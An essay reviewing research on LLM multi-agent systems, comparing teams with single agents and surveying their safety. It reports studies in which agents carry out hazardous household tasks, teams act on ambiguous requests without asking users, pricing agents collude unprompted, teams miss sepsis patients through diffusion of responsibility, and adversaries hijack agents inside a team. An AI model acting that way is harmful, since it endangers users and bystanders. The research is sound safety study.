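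According to the paper's appendix, the reasoning model filled both roles in the "mixed" version of LLM-Debate, which should make it the same system as the reasoning-only version, yet it solved 17 problems instead of 8. The appendix also lists a science debate from the chat-only experiment in which Qwen-2.5-32B filled both roles. It scored 39.2%, against 32.8% for the version labelled as using only that model. Either the appendix is wrong, some other setting changed, or results vary a lot between runs. Any of these would weaken the evidence for the smaller gains.

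Ye and colleagues also don't report costs or the score of a single call on the same test questions. *MAS²*, whose generated teams also mix models, reports both. GPT-5-Mini alone scored 87.3% on MATH for $1.22. When MAS² could also use Gemini 2.5 Pro and several weaker models, it scored 90.6%, a real improvement, but cost $16.14, 13 times as much.

### MAS-GPT on harder tasks

The harshest outside test of MAS-GPT comes from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMAS*, mostly researchers at Amazon Web Services, who used it as a baseline for their evolutionary search. Their benchmarks are much closer to agents' practical work than those in the original paper. BBEH contains difficult reasoning puzzles, WorkBench consists of office tasks such as scheduling meetings, and the two SWE-Bench sets ask for repairs to real software projects. These are the percentages of tasks solved with Claude 3.5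 Sonnet as the backend model:

| Benchmark | Single agent with tools | Majority vote | MAS-GPT | EvoMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH | 33.2 | 36.4 | 18.9 | 44.5 |
| WorkBench | 40.1 | 39.3 | 14.4 | 44.5 |
| SWE-Bench-Lite | 23.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 | 33.9 |
| SWE-Bench-Verified | 33.6 | 30.3 | 3.1 | 42.7 |

MAS-GPT also scored lower than the single agent on all four benchmarks with two other backend models. Only 71.5% of its programs ran on BBEH, and only 1.2% on SWE-Bench-Lite.

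This is a hard test for a model trained on short questions. Hu and colleagues asked MAS-GPT to write systems for their agents' programming interface, which they described to it but which had never appeared in its training data. They were also promoting a competing method. The results count against the broader claim that MAS-GPT generalises, though they don't contradict its scores on maths questions. A user who wanted help with a software project would have been much better off with one ordinary agent.

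### Teams and single agents at equal cost

Other researchers have asked whether a team is better than one agent with the same budget. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. Across three model families, the single agent matched or outperformed the teams. Tran and Kiela's theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality. If X is the full context, Y is the message one agent writes about it, and Z is what the next agent concludes from Y alone, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. Passing on a message can lose information about the context but can't add any. The argument's weakness is that a single agent may not use the full context well, in which case a team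 that splits it might do better despite the loss.

In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared self-consistency using five samples with six systems that design or adapt their own teams. The six include ADAS, AFlow and DyLAN but not MAS-GPT. The table shows the most accurate of the six on each benchmark, with GPT-5 as the backend model. Costs include any search for a design.

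| Benchmark | Self-consistency | Cost | Best automatic system | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 87.4% | $46 | 87.0% (MaAS) | $39 |
| HLE-Maths (very hard maths) | 33.9% | $116 | 38.2% (MAS-Zero) | $1,288 |
| SWE-Bench Lite (software repair) | 57.1% | $286 | 56.0% (DyLAN) | $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (document research) | 83.9% | $67 | 81.6% (MaAS) | $126 |

Picking the best of six after seeing the results favours the automatic systems, but they still lead on only one benchmark. However, the self-consistency scores are also the best of several runs, and *PACE* (2026), an analysis that pools published comparisons, notes that this biases the results against the teams. The claim that automatic systems "consistently underperform" is also too strong. On HLE-Maths, MAS-Orchestra scored 37.6% for $147, nearly four points above self-consistency at about a quarter more cost.

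Jwalapuram and colleagues found more damaging problems inside the systems. Seven of the 14 final workflows that AFlow designed just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers, which amounts to self-consistency after an expensive search. In DyLAN with GPT-5, the agents agreed unanimously from the start on over 90% of questions, so they had little to discuss.

The same researchers also built a task that suits a team of agents. Each question gives tables of share prices and several investors' trades, and asks who could first have reached a target profit. In their hand-built system, one agent parses the question, others extract prices and calculate profits for each investor in parallel, and an ordinary Python program compares the results. With GPT-5, the system scored 96.5% for $555, while self-consistency scored 57.0% for $478. With the weaker GPT-4o, the two were almost equal.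 The GPT-5 result is the strongest for teams in any of these comparisons, but the researchers designed the task and the system together, and the Python program does some of the work. A single agent with the same program would have been a useful control.

Hu and colleagues also found that a team outperformed a single agent at equal cost. On SWE-Bench-Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single agent solved 33.6% of tasks, and it did no better when it kept working until it had used 29 million tokens, as many as EvoMAS. Choosing the best of ten attempts raised its score to 37.8% but used 40 million tokens, while EvoMAS reached 42.7%. However, a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, designed EvoMAS's teams. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet in every role, EvoMAS scored 79.1% and the single agent 71.4% at equal cost. But the appendix gives 72.2% for what appears to be the same EvoMAS set-up, which would reduce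 its lead to 0.8 percentage points.

One of the comparisons that *PACE* collects shows smaller gains. At similar levels of computation, debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents, in which agents build on a previous group's answers, by 2.7.

All these experiments are small compared with the largest commercial systems. The May 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites a report by the Chinese company Moonshot that its Kimi K2.6 can coordinate up to 300 agents over 4,000 steps. A team of that size can divide up work that would take one agent far too long, and a benchmark of short questions can't measure this advantage.

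## Mid-2025 to 2026: research agents and the safety of multi-agent systems

MAS-GPT and most of the systems in MASLab only answer questions. From mid-2025, the group also built agents that carry out research tasks by writing and running code, searching the web and deciding what to try next. The group trained ML-Agent (May 2025) with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model using a score for each attempt. MAS-GPT had only learned to imitate examples. X-Master (July 2025) divided the work on hard questions between a solver, a critic, a rewriter and a selector. ML-Master 2.0 (January 2026) worked on long machine-learning projects.

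### EvoMaster: one framework for many research agents

*EvoMaster* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared framework for such agents with three nested loops. Chen is the paper's only corresponding author. In the inner loop, an agent reasons, acts and observes the result, for example by editing a program and running its tests. The middle loop generates a hypothesis, runs the inner loop to test it and uses an external score to select what to keep. The outer loop turns finished studies into prompts, skills or notes for later ones.

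With GPT-5.4 as the backend model, EvoMaster averaged 58.0% on ten benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for Codex, the best of three general-purpose agents. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of machine-learning competitions, EvoMaster won a medal in 75.8% of attempts, compared with 40.9% for Codex. However, EvoMaster used workflows tailored to the benchmarks, such as a paper-reproduction workflow that audits the code and repairs it using a judge's feedback. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the three loops and how much from the tailoring. It also provides little evidence about the outer loop, since the benchmarks mainly test single studies.

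The claim that EvoMaster costs 35.6% less than Codex depends on one benchmark. On Combinatorial Construction, a set of four mathematical tasks, EvoMaster cost $54 per task and Codex about $107. Across the other nine benchmarks, their average costs were almost equal, at about $4.61 and $4.66.

For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, EvoMaster uses the same four roles as X-Master. It scored 41.1%, while Codex scored 31.4% with the same backend model. The workflow produced a substantial gain, though switching to GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the backend raised the score further.

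Zhu and colleagues don't discuss harm in their results, discussion or methods, although agents that run code and use outside tools can do more damage than a program that answers exam questions. The outer loop is a particular concern because it changes how later agents work. The framework lets a person approve each change, but it also allows an automatic rule or no check. If the check only measures task performance, a harmful shortcut that raises the score could spread to later studies.

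### Two impact statements and the group's own safety work

Chen doesn't appear to have published his own views on the safety of multi-agent systems, so readers have to infer from the papers how the group's work on capability relates to its work on safety.

The MAS-GPT paper's short impact statement compares the possible harms to those of language models in general, such as misuse, and adds that they "do not require further elaboration in this context". The MASLab paper has almost the same sentence.

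There is some justification for this, because a generated system contains no new model, and all its text comes from a backend model that usually has its own safety training. The systems in both papers also mostly answer exam questions. But the group's earlier work suggests that the arrangement of agents affects safety too. In MATRIX, a model simulates the people affected by its answer and then revises the answer to make it less harmful. If an arrangement of simulated agents can make a model's output safer, a different arrangement could presumably make it less safe.

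The group also built a safety benchmark for embodied agents, which plan actions for a robot or a simulated body. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) contains 750 tasks in a simulated home, 450 of them hazardous. Chen is the corresponding author, and Jing Shao, who shared that role with Chen on the MAS-GPT paper, is a co-author.

The tasks come in three types. Six hundred are detailed tasks, such as "Break the Vase", half of them hazardous and half safe. Another 100 describe a hazard at four levels of abstraction, from a specific action to a general aim such as damaging property. The remaining 50 are longer tasks with a safety condition, such as turning off a stove burner within two steps of turning it on.

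Yin and colleagues tested nine agent designs without giving any of them safety instructions. The table shows results, in percentages, for six of the designs with GPT-4 as the backend model. GPT-4 also judged whether a plan would complete the task, and its judgments matched those of human raters about 91% of the time.

| Agent design | Detailed hazards refused | Detailed hazards carried out | Abstract hazards refused | Long tasks completed safely |
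|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10 | 48 | 32 | 4 |
| ProgPrompt | 7 | 68 | 20 | 50 |
| MLDT | 5 | 69 | 15 | 49 |
| LLM-Planner | 0 | 46 | 31 | 14 |
| KARMA | 0 | 47 | 0 | 70 |
| CoELA | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

The best refusal rate was 10% on detailed hazards and 32% on abstract ones. Agents that refused any instructions did so more often when the instruction stated the harm openly. LLM-Planner's refusals rose from 10% for the most specific instructions to 63% for the most abstract. This pattern is a problem for a household robot, since people are more likely to ask for a specific action than to say they want to damage property.

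An agent can also avoid harm because it is not capable of completing a hazardous task. To estimate how often agents failed on purpose, Yin and colleagues compared their success rates on hazardous and safe tasks. Let θ be an agent's success rate on the safe tasks it accepts, and α the share of accepted hazardous tasks in which it notices the danger and deliberately fails. Its success rate on accepted hazardous tasks should then be θ(1 − α), and the difference between the two rates, θα, is the rate of deliberate failure. An agent that completes 60% of safe tasks and 45% of hazardous ones would have a deliberate failure rate of 15%.

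This assumes that the two sets are equally difficult, which is plausible because plans in both average about five steps. By this estimate, agents using GPT-4 refused or deliberately failed at most about a quarter of the detailed hazardous tasks. Poor planning therefore prevented more of the harm than caution did, and CoELA appears safe mainly because it rarely completes tasks.

Changing the language model made little difference. GPT-4 and three open models differed by less than 3 percentage points in their average rate of refusal and deliberate failure on detailed hazards. Yin and colleagues conclude that an agent's design affects its safety more than its language model does. When they added parts of other designs to the ProgPrompt agent, the share of long tasks it completed safely rose from 50% to 84%, though it refused no more of the detailed hazards.

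This conclusion fits poorly with the idea that the risks are just those of language models. But all the models refused so rarely that their refusal rates could hardly differ, and most of the models are now old. The finding also comes from a revised version of the paper that includes a model from 2025, so it may be more recent than the impact statements. Since most of the nine designs use a single agent, the benchmark provides little evidence about teams.

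### Do teams add risks of their own?

The largest safety test of generated multi-agent systems comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Shao also works. In *TrinityGuard*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) generated 300 systems for tasks such as coding, scheduling and database work, using a tool called EvoAgentX rather than MAS-GPT. They tested each system adversarially for 20 types of risk, and a language model judged whether the system had behaved safely.

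The systems passed 6.8% of tests for risks that a single agent can have, 13.2% for risks in communication between agents, and 1.3% for risks in the system as a whole. These very low scores suggest that automatically generated teams have almost no defences unless someone adds them. But they don't show that teams are less safe than single agents, because the evaluation didn't include comparable tests of a single agent. Each group of risks also had its own tests, so the lower score for system-wide risks could just mean that those tests were harder.

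The exact figures are also open to doubt. The researchers describe "much higher pass rates" for two of the six system-wide risks, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.3%. They leave a systematic study of the judge's accuracy to future work.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, compared a team with a single model. They gave GPT-4o ambiguous requests, such as one for a trip to a city that shares its name with others. On its own, GPT-4o asked what the user meant. They then used GPT-4o for every role in a travel team, where a planner passed instructions to four booking agents, and in a similar team for share trading. In all four scenarios, with three runs each, the team went ahead without asking. One planner chose one of several cities named Springfield and planned the trip.

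With only 12 team runs, the exact failure rate is uncertain, but the contrast is striking. It may have more to do with the roles than with the number of agents. The planner's job was to produce an itinerary, and a single model with the same narrow instructions might not have asked either. This distinction hardly matters to a user whose team has booked the wrong city. MAS-GPT's systems also have no step for consulting the user, which is fine for exam questions but could be costly when the agents spend money.

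The same study includes risks that are less relevant to the group's systems. For example, three agents selling the same product kept prices high or raised them together in 4 of 15 runs, without being told to collude. Those agents were competing for profit, while the agents in Chen's systems share a goal.

The best evidence about cooperative teams comes from Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the builders had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. At $4,000 each, that averages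 $1,080 across the 100 patients.

A single agent did the job in some runs, while in others a manager divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7.

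Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams, but the gap fell to 4 points after accounting for these three behaviours. This drop probably overstates the behaviours' importance, because a successful fix raises the score almost by definition, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

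The results also best support the position in the impact statements. On the sepsis task, the gap was only about 5 points with Opus 4.1 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, it was 3 points with Mythos Preview and between 12 and 17 with the other models. So teams don't always make a model much less safe, and the failures are familiar ones, such as missing a problem or favouring cost. The benchmark also treats the single agent's compromise as the right one, although a hospital with a fixed budget might prefer a different one.

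Teams arguably have the same kinds of risk as single models, but their safety still seems to need separate discussion. The same model can do almost as well in a team as alone on one task and far worse on another, so safety tests of the model alone don't predict how a team will behave. The subject was already known when the MAS-GPT preprint came out in March 2025. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a taxonomy of multi-agent risks that other researchers had published a month earlier.

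### Making safety part of the design

Srinivasan and colleagues tried to close the gap with a group chat and several forms of review, including reviews that looked specifically for safety problems. None worked consistently, though the chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task. This matters for systems like those from Chen's group, which often rely on a critic to catch mistakes.

Teams did best when one agent, the safety lead, was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file, and the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by 32 points over the ordinary team, compared with the single agent's advantage of 24 points. The safety lead alone added 26 points but was less consistent across models. On the news task, the combination brought most models' teams close to the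 single agent, though a gap of 8 points remained with Opus 4.6. All these results come from Claude models, and other models may respond differently.

Both measures are just changes to roles and prompts, which a search program or a model like MAS-GPT could make automatically if safety were part of its objective. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, tested this idea by adding an adversary to a search based on AFlow. One model proposes a team, and another looks for the most harmful way to take over one of its agents. The search then tries to maximise

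q(a) + η s(a′)

where q(a) is the quality of team a's work in normal use, s(a′) is its safety when the adversary controls an agent, and η sets the weight given to safety. The designer sees the strongest attacks and revises the team, and the adversary tries again.

The table shows safety scores from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest. Each score is the average of the five worst results. The initial teams already had common safeguards, such as limits on which tools each agent can use.

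| Task | Initial team, no attack | Initial team, under attack | MaMa team, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Writing financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Writing code | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

When writing articles and code, MaMa's teams were almost as safe under attack as the initial teams were when not attacked. Their work was also close in quality to that of teams found by searching for quality alone. But designing for a stronger adversary could lower quality. When the adversary controlled three agents during the search, the personal assistant's quality score fell from 3.4 to 1.5.

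Many of the resulting teams allow a risky action only if one agent requests it, another drafts it and a third approves it. A single agent lacks this protection, because an attacker who controls it can carry out all three steps. A well-designed team could therefore be safer than a single agent against this kind of attack, though Nöther and colleagues didn't test that directly.

MAS-GPT could include safety in a similar way, by adding a safety score to the count of correct answers used to select the systems it learns from. MaMa tries 25 attacks on each candidate team. Doing the same for MAS-GPT's 40 or so base systems would take about 1,000 runs per test task, compared with the roughly 489,000 runs used to score their answers. Finding suitable tasks would be harder, because an agent has few opportunities to cause harm while answering a maths question.
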